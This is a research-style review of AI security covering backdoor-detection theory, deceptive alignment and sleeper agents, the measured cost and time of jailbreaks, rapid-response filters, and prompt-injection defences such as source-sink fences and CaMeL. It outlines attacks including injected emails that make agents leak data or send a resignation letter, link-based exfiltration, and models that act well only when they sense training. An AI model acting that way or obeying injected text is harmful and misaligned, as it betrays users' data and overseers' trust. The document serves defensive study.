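They also have a method for yes-or-no functions of n bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether the number of set bits in some group is odd or even. The method works if every weight is either zero or fairly large, which is true of shallow decision trees and of functions that depend on only a few bits. The defender queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from trusted data. An attacker can't change which parities matter without making the model noticeably inaccurate, so the rebuilt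 model is essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The method is fast for some of these functions that computer scientists conjecture no fast method can learn from random examples alone.

The true function only has to be close to one with the right structure, and the labels can be noisy. But the proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known region, which loan applications and photographs are not. The true function does need some structure, because if it is completely random, its values on other inputs give no information about its value at x. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that cleaning the model in that case takes about as much data as training a new one.

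Nobody knows whether the tasks people use neural networks for have enough structure of this kind. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is "randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way". For now, the bank in the example can't use any of these methods unless it has good reason to think the risk of default follows a simple formula.

There is some evidence that working on each input as it arrives can help more generally. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies attacks that fool a whole class of defenders. It proves, under several cryptographic assumptions, that a defence doing extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model.

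### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, kept the goal of detection but changed what the defender has to detect. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the defender has to judge a single input while the model is running, and doesn't have to say whether the model has a backdoor somewhere. The game has four steps:

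1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f and a random input or f* and the trigger. The defender can examine the function in full and has to say which pair it is.

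The attacker must not know the trigger when choosing f. Suppose the class contains the functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* could choose an f that answers 1 on x* and an f* that answers 1 somewhere else. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function with a single 1 in a random place and a random input on which it answers 0, so the defender could not tell the two cases apart.

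The two 2024 papers limit the attacker in different ways. In the paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, the attacker can choose the input but not the true function. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the function, but the trigger is selected at random.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win by relearning the function. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function, uses only these to predict the output on the given input, and repeats this many times with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function, the defender flags the input. Because each sample is small, it has at most about a one-in-five chance of including an input where the backdoor changed the function's output. The predictions therefore mostly reflect the original function, and a random trigger is unlikely to be one of the few inputs on which they are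 wrong.

How well this works depends on the VC dimension, which measures flexibility and determines how many examples learning takes. If the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor affects one input in 100,000, each sample has about 20,000 inputs and the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time. If ε isn't small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, no defender can win reliably. In this sense, defence without limits on computation is exactly as hard as learning.

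The general version of this strategy takes exponential time. For a defender with realistic computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that any class that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend, but the reverse isn't true. Their counterexample is a large set of random functions. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f. The proof assumes that every program has access to a shared random function. Nobody has found a natural class that is efficient to defend but not to learn.

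Decision trees are a natural case in which defence is at least faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to the input, and each possible series ends in a "leaf" that holds the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after 20 questions covers about one input in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to use a leaf about this deep, but in a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a 0.1% chance of reaching any such leaf. The defender can count the questions and flag the input if there are too many, which takes no longer than using the tree once.

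Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. Such defences can be hard to design. In one of their examples, a logical formula contains a backdoor, but every component of the formula receives only common patterns of inputs, even when the trigger is present. A monitor looking for unusual activity in individual components would miss the backdoor.

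Some classes of function have no efficient defence. One is the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which can represent almost any practical program. The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. An attacker can use it to hide a changed answer to a single input, and an efficient defender can then do no better than guess. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for all neural networks if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

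A real attacker may not be free to choose any function, because many backdoors get into a model only through mislabelled training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker limited to this method can't plant a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. The attack works only if training on the poisoned examples teaches the model the rule, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training.

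Kaneko tested this on four language models with two kinds of secret rule about lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models performed at chance. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

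The defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing tool to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger was a combination of a few strings, but when it was a combination of ten, the tool usually failed to find it within 10,000 examples.

### Backdoors as a model of deceptive AI

Alignment researchers study backdoors partly because they worry about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well whenever subtle cues suggest that it is in training, and differently when those cues are missing. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) said that current training methods improve average-case behaviour well but give no strong worst-case guarantees. In terms of the game, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input, rare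 in training, on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Detection at run time suits this case because a developer can monitor a model while people use it.

The main flaw in the analogy is the random trigger. In Christiano and colleagues' setup, the attacker has to make a backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger, and their general defence depends on this. In deceptive alignment there is no attacker, and the bad behaviour arises from the model's design and training data. Relearning the function may then not help, because a similar learning process produced the deception. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that how much the theorems show about deception depends on how strong the analogy is.

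Experiments with planted backdoors have a similar problem. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", language models with backdoors that survived safety training. *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024), an AI safety podcast episode, discusses whether such models properly represent deceptive alignment. One difference is that the experimenters know the trigger and can produce as many examples of it as they like. If a model became deceptive without anyone intending it, nobody would have the labelled examples that Kaneko's defender needs.

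Christiano and colleagues expect mechanistic defences to transfer better. A monitor that could recognise the computation a model uses to detect that it is in training wouldn't depend on how the deception arose. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but trained networks are already hard to interpret, and this could hide a trigger just as well. A developer, however, can examine the whole training process, while the defender in the game sees only the finished function. Christiano and colleagues would like versions of the game that give the defender more information about how the function was made.

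## What is gained by making attacks slow, costly or short-lived?

Even if a determined attacker eventually gets past every defence, it matters whether the attack takes ten minutes or ten months, how much it costs, and how long the same method keeps working. A company that runs a model as an online service has some control over all three.

Banks have long accepted this kind of security. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so a thief with unlimited guesses would soon find the right one. But if the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, the thief has only a 0.03% chance of guessing a randomly chosen PIN.

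### What a cap on attempts can do

If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A strict cap on attempts can make a weak filter useful. When p is 1%, an attacker limited to ten attempts has about a 10% chance of success, as in the earlier image classifier example, while an attacker allowed a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance.

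Some current models are near this 1%. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the testing company Gray Swan publishes its results, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The table shows this chance for two models released in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

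| Model and subject | One attempt (measured) | 10 attempts (if independent) | 100 attempts (if independent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

The formula can be badly wrong because real attempts are not independent. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic published in November 2025, gives measured success rates for prompt injection of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. The formula would have predicted 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The gap is probably there because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose half of all targets never break and the other half break 2% of the time. The average rate is 1%, but a hundred attempts would succeed against only 43% of targets,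 rather than the 63% the formula predicts.

Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. Gray Swan counts each message to a model in its red-teaming arena as an attempt, and 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, or about 1,260 each. Of these attempts, 2.8% broke the model's safeguards, but only 1,179 participants, about one in four, ever succeeded. If everyone had a 2.8% chance each time, 94% of people would succeed within their first hundred attempts. Some of those who never succeeded probably gave up early, but the successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, so skill presumably mattered too.

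### Why an AI model is harder to lock than a bank card

A failed jailbreak can show the attacker what to change, whereas a wrong PIN only rules out one number. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the attacker has a 43% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with 10% if the chance stayed at 1%.

A PIN lockout also protects one particular account, and a second card doesn't give the thief another three guesses at it. With an AI service, every customer account leads to the same model. Someone with fifty accounts and ten attempts on each has 500 attempts. If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. Organised groups can send far more than that. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 29 million exchanges with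 Claude to extract the model's capabilities, though the alleged aim was to copy the model rather than jailbreak it.

If the developer has released the model's weights for download, nobody can count the attempts. Releasing weights also weakens the limits on models that run only as a service, because attackers can practise on the downloaded models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that then worked on leading commercial systems.

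Strict lockouts would also affect honest customers. Few people mistype their own PIN three times in a row, but a security engineer's ordinary work can look like an attack. If a filter wrongly flagged 5% of an engineer's sessions, a rule that closed accounts after three flags would close the engineer's account after about 60 sessions.

### Looking at a user's whole history

A developer can also look for patterns across queries instead of counting them. An automated attack on an image classifier often sends thousands of nearly identical pictures. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed storing each user's queries and flagging accounts whose queries are too similar. Tramèr's theorem about detectors doesn't apply here because it concerns detectors that judge one image at a time.

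Later versions of the idea stopped almost all standard attacks. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) then tested them with adaptive attacks in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. They first measured how similar two queries could be before the defence reacted, then kept their queries just different enough to avoid triggering it. Success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several image datasets.

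Some evidence suggests that query history helps more with language models. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack whose only feedback is whether a filter flagged each query. The attack found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The finished jailbreak is hard to catch in a single conversation, but the search for it sets off a great many flags, so Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring across interactions. An attacker could respond by spreading the search over many accounts, and the developer would then also have to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker.

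Anthropic already relies partly on such monitoring. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 12, 2026), the company says it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. It admits that this has "real costs for us with customers", some of whom presumably don't want their data stored. The company doesn't say in the statement how many attackers the monitoring catches.

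### Repairing the filter after each new jailbreak

The developer can also shorten the life of each jailbreak. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a filter can learn to block a new kind of jailbreak from only a few examples. Their method has four steps:

1. Identify a jailbreak that has worked. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer afterwards, for instance through slow human review, but not in time to stop it.
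2. Ask a language model to write variants that use the same trick for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts at this for each kind of jailbreak.
3. Retrain the filter on the variants, mixed with ordinary requests.
4. Adjust the filter's threshold, with the aim of refusing no more ordinary requests than before. In the tests, refusals still rose slightly.

The experiments used six kinds of jailbreak against three language models, GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight ones, each behind the same filter. They also held back an altered version of each kind from the filter. For example, if the filter had seen requests in one type of code, the altered version used another.

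After retraining on a single example of each kind of attack, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold, and that of the altered versions more than 15-fold. Peng and colleagues also tried four other ways of updating the defence. The best of these, a set of automatically written text patterns, cut the success rate of same-kind attacks more than 15-fold but did much worse on the altered versions.

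Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. When the filter trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks of the two types combined still succeeded 12% of the time. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest cut the success rate by about 40%, but some stronger models did worse than weaker ones.

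Peng and colleagues designed the altered versions in advance, so no attacker studied the retrained filter and adapted to it. The 15-fold reduction was therefore measured against fixed attacks, and such results have often misled developers. Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how the response works might exploit it.

However, rapid response doesn't need the new filter to hold forever, only for repairs to take less time and effort than finding the next jailbreak. A partial win would be to keep each new jailbreak from staying useful for more than, say, three days, even as attackers keep looking for more. Testing this would take many rounds of repair, with the attackers seeing each new filter.

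The value of a three-day limit depends on what the attacker wants. It would disrupt a weapons project that needs the model's help for months, but it would do nothing if a single answer is enough. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate when one harmful output can directly cause serious damage.

The developer also has to find out about the jailbreak. This is easiest when most of the people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use the same methods as the malicious ones. The developer may never see even one example of a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret and rarely uses. Bounties for reporting jailbreaks and cooperation between companies both help. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, the members of this industry body agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks.

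Anthropic used this method to repair Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon's report gave the company an example to work from, and a new classifier was ready within 18 days, but it raised more false alarms. Nobody could exploit the weakness in the meantime, but only because the model was offline. Anthropic has since said that it will begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and that a team will monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

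### Measuring security in hours

Progress of this kind needs a finer measure than whether a system was broken, such as how long skilled people take to break it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in 10 minutes on the earlier model, but needed more than 7 hours on the later one. They still broke every system they tested.

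Scoring both models as "broken" would hide a more than 40-fold increase in the time an attack took. Attacks were much easier in the early days of ChatGPT, when people could get an answer to almost any forbidden question by adding one widely shared text called "Do Anything Now", according to CNAS (2026), a US think tank. Still, seven hours is only a working day for an expert. That may deter a curious teenager, but an organised group could easily spend that long. The figure also depends on who does the testing and what they already know, so times from different teams aren't comparable.

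### Measuring security in dollars

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with FAR.AI, try to estimate what a universal jailbreak costs. They tested four leading models in July 2026 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester built another 500 by hand. They first tested each combination on eight harmful requests in each subject. Those that worked on at least half were tested on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on the full set of 72. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one subject.

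| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The more detailed version of their cost estimate multiplies the price of one query by the number of queries needed to test a combination and the number of combinations an attacker has to try before one works. It also corrects for near-duplicates. Suppose 2% of combinations are universal, so the attacker tries 50 on average. A careful attacker tests each combination on eight requests and continues to the full 103 only if it passes. If one in ten passes, this takes an average of 17.5 queries per combination and 875 in total. At 30 cents per query, the search costs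 about $260. An attacker who ran the full test on every combination would pay about $1,500.

The $14,200 figure is an estimated lower bound, because Timm and colleagues never found a universal jailbreak for those models and so could not measure the price of one. It comes from the same formula as the cap on attempts. If 0.3% of random combinations were universal, a sample of 1,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding none suggests that the true share is below 0.3%, so an attacker would need to try more than 330 combinations on average. The same figure appears for biological threats on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random search also found nothing. It therefore depends on how many combinations the researchers tried, and beyond setting a minimum it is little evidence of how strong each model is. The real price could be just above $14,200 or a hundred times higher.

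The measured cost of an attack depends on the method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for cyber threats on Grok 4.5, while the detailed estimate is $206 for a careful attacker and $954 for one who runs the full test every time. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their estimate, the order of the models stayed the same, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

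The low prices are also what an unskilled attacker would pay. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one subject, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with this expertise would often succeed with the first or second combination, so a cap of ten would hardly matter.

Grading errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the models. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic judges against human labels for 600 answers. The judges missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the judges' count. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were technically correct, so some may have been useless to an attacker.

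The largest limitation is that all the attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, although they note that these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Their test can therefore expose weak models, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable. FAR.AI similarly describes the leaderboard as a minimum standard that doesn't certify any model as secure.

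Both models that passed have had other failures. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers had already bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June, though only for a narrow set of tasks. Neither case contradicts the leaderboard, which covers only universal jailbreaks built from its own toolkit.

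An attacker can also choose which model to attack. If Grok 4.5 can give the same dangerous help as Fable 5, an attacker can get that help for about $58, however well Anthropic protects Fable 5. Fable 5's safeguards therefore add protection only against dangerous help that easily broken models can't give.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about this last point. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that it aimed to make universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce" and to keep all others narrow. It argued that the government had evidence of only one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic wrote that if such a finding justified withdrawing a model, no leading developer could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process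 set out in law. It also said the government's letter contained no details of the security concern.

The government's case is harder to reconstruct because much of it comes through Anthropic and the press. According to a Center for AI Safety newsletter, the concern was that Fable 5 could search for software vulnerabilities, a use its safeguards were supposed to block. The newsletter also mentions a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in which Anthropic reportedly agreed to look for security risks in its models and notify the government of malicious activity.

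Anthropic's own documents partly support the government's side. On June 12, the company mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it did not acknowledge until June 30 that Fable 5 had written exploit code for one of them. In a later post, Anthropic lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category that Fable 5's filters are meant to block. A filter that lets through what it is meant to block has failed at its stated task, even if the failure did little harm.

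The same post contains a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It adds up scores for the four criteria Anthropic had proposed in June. For example, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, and one that takes months of specialist work to discover scores zero for ease of discovery. Reviewers can raise the final rating if the total seems to understate the danger, for instance when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

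The capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer is rated 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

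This is a reason to value delay. If safeguards hold for a year, and defenders have by then fixed the flaws that the model could have found, a later jailbreak does much less damage. But the comparison with existing tools is weak because those tools include other companies' models, some of which are easy to jailbreak. As those models improve, more jailbreaks of Fable 5 would rate 0, even though attackers in general had become more dangerous. Each developer could then excuse its own failures by pointing to other developers' failures.

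Amazon's bypass would probably also rate 0 on this scale, because weaker models could write the same exploit code. That rating would not be independent, since Anthropic was a party to the dispute and published the scale after it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum made a wider industry proposal in November 2026, for a rating system similar to CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use, which closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria.

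### Attackers who use AI

An estimate of the hours or dollars needed for an attack holds only for the tools attackers had when it was measured. The AI Security Institute's figure of seven hours was for human experts. If an AI system could do the same search at the same speed, and the search could be split into separate parts, a hundred copies would finish in about four minutes. Developers of attack tools are already working towards this kind of automation. The CyberScoop episode describes training AI attackers by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for attacks that work.

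Automation helps defenders too. In Peng and colleagues' method, a language model writes the variants, so a developer can prepare a thousand training examples without anyone writing them by hand. A hundred AI attackers searching at once also produce far more suspicious queries than one person working for a day, so monitoring is more likely to catch them, unless they do most of their searching on a downloaded model.

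Timm and colleagues plan to include adaptive attacks in later versions of their standard. If one of these attacks finds a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the leaderboard will have a measured price for jailbreaking that model, which could be well below $14,200.

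## Can harm be limited when the model has already been fooled?

Filters, caps on attempts and quick repairs are all meant to stop attacks or make them harder. A developer can also assume that some attacks will fool the model, and limit the harm that follows. This matters most for prompt injection, where the danger is what an AI agent does after reading malicious text. For example, an agent that can't send anything can't leak a tax return, even if the text has fooled it completely.

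In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) ask which useful agents can offer reliable security guarantees, because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The defender then needs to know only which text is untrusted and what the agent is about to do, both of which ordinary software can track, and no longer has to recognise malicious text.

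### Planning for attacks that succeed

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's efforts to protect the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an AI attacker to look for weaknesses. One attack it found was an email with instructions to resign on the user's behalf. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the CEO a resignation letter. OpenAI trained the agent to resist such attacks, but wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

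OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) puts more emphasis on limiting the damage. It explains that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks people use on each other. One 2025 attack, written as a routine email about staff records, worked half the time in testing. A filter that tries to catch such an email has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore recommends designing agents so that successful manipulation has little effect. Similarly, companies expect some customers to lie, so their software limits the refunds that customer service staff can give.

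The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison with scams. It argues that people fall for scams because they are trusting or in a hurry, and training can help them, but the weakness in language models is a technical one that OpenAI is responsible for fixing. This is a fair point about who is to blame, but limiting what agents can do becomes more urgent if nobody can fix the model. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted by Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, also wanted much clearer boundaries on what these systems may do.

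The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C advises developers to constrain the system's actions with ordinary code, and endorses the rule that a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. He also recommends logging failed actions, because attackers usually need practice. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool.

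### Why databases were easier to fix

Security engineers have largely solved a problem that looks much the same. Programs use a language called SQL to give commands to databases. A careless website might paste whatever a visitor types into a command such as "find the customer named ___". A visitor who types carefully chosen SQL instead of a name can then add their own command, which the database will run.

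The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the website sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats whatever fills the blank as a name. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

A language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, with no separate place for untrusted text. A developer can put markers around the email, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has at best learned to follow them most of the time. This is why spotlighting and similar defences failed against adaptive attacks. Willison (2026) describes research suggesting that models are influenced more by the style of a passage than by the labels showing who wrote it.

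Even if a model could separate instructions from data perfectly, it would still need to determine which instructions to follow, because users often want an agent to act on instructions it finds, as when they say "do everything on my to-do list". Databases don't have this problem, because their users never want a customer's name run as a command. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted test tasks by how much the user let outside text determine the agent's actions. A fixed attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the text determined what to do, and in no more than 63.9% when the user had named the action.

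### Sources and sinks in an email assistant

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from traditional security engineering, to find weak points. An attack needs both a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

Suppose Alice has an assistant that can read her mail and send messages. The inbox is a source because anyone can write to it, and sending is a sink because a message can carry private information to an outsider. Alice asks for a summary of her unread mail, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward her tax documents to an unfamiliar address. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker's text has travelled from the source to the sink, and the assistant has sent her documents to an outsider.

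Writing a summary for Alice doesn't require sending anything, so ordinary software can switch off the sending tool for this task. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, calls this a fence and gives a computer-checked proof that it works, but only if it is in place by the time the assistant reads its first untrusted email. If the assistant opens the attacker's email and then a bank statement before sending is switched off, the model can leak the statement. Switching off sending after the email but before the statement is still too late, because the assistant may have private data in memory from an earlier session.

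The proof then covers anything the attacker might write. It assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single action, and that the private data doesn't affect when the model obeys. It also covers only leaks, not other harms such as deleting files.

The obvious drawback of the fence is that the assistant can't send replies. Dongol's definition of security doesn't account for this, so an assistant forbidden to do anything would count as secure. If Alice wants to answer her mail, the sink has to stay open, but software can narrow it, for example by requiring her approval for each message. Dongol shows that if her approval merely unlocks the sending tool, a misled model can use it to send her private data instead of her reply. If she approves the exact message, the model can send only that message.

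Approval also depends on people paying attention. Willison reports an experiment by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent. Each tester was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Approval is therefore a weak safeguard when an agent asks for it constantly. OpenAI's Safe Url is designed to ask less often. It asks the user or blocks the transfer only when it detects that information from the conversation is about to go to a third party.

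Rules written in code can also have holes. Anthropic limits which web addresses Claude can open, so that an attacker can't trick it into leaking private data by visiting an address that contains the data. The permitted addresses originally included links on pages that Claude had already opened. Willison describes how a researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site that used this exception to learn a user's name, home city and employer from the links Claude chose to follow. Anthropic removed the exception, which closed that route however an attacker words the request, whereas a filter retrained on one malicious text may still miss the next. The fix also made the tool less useful, because Claude can no longer use it to follow links from page to page.

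### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

An assistant is more useful if it can act on what it reads. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is designed to let assistants do this without letting untrusted text control what they do. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. One plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools.

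Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a user who asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the other model extract Bob's address, and sends a reminder there. The program already contains the text of the reminder.
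2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it with its origin and with who may read it.
3. The second model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planning model, and records that it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the address and its tags against a rule. If the recipient is already trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user or refuse.

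Suppose the email is malicious and fools the second model completely. The model can return the attacker's address in place of Bob's, but it can't make the program search for tax documents or send a second message. Willison's original design would still have sent the reminder to the wrong address, but CaMeL's rule in step 4 catches this.

The arrangement resembles a parameterised query. The user's request fixes the commands, and untrusted text can only fill in the blanks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can take only the actions in a plan made from trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's branches the agent follows, but can't add a new one. Separate rules, like the one about recipients, govern where data may go. These protections don't require a model to recognise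 an attack, but they do require correct software and sensible rules.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Test results fit the guarantee. Ma and colleagues attacked ten defences with an automated method that revised its injections after seeing which ones worked. PIGuard, a filter, blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but the revised attacks succeeded 28% of the time. CaMeL gave the best protection of the ten overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary task completion on four of the five models.

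The size of that drop varies a lot. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, ran CaMeL on the AgentDojo tests. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival completed 59. Task completion also depends on the model. Without any such defence, Peters-Gill and colleagues' agents completed from 23% of the same 97 tasks, with a small Gemini model, to 89%, with GPT-5.5.

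Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the same models with and without CaMeL on a different set of 112 professional tasks, in which a lead agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Writing a complete plan in advance is hard, and stronger models do it better. If this trend continues, CaMeL will reduce completion rates less as models improve, while providing the same guarantee.

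Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested attacks on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents. Injections succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, and 0.2% when every agent used it. These were the benchmark's own attacks, so the 12.9% could well be higher against an attacker who adapts. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, but they warn against taking this as evidence of general robustness.

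The remaining 0.2% arose when one agent passed data to another. In one demonstration, a lead agent got information about job applicants from a database agent and asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated this instruction as untrusted data, but the lead agent pasted the summary into its request to the third agent. The third agent took the whole request as coming from its user and included the outsider in its plan. The system leaked the data even though each agent had kept to its own guarantee.

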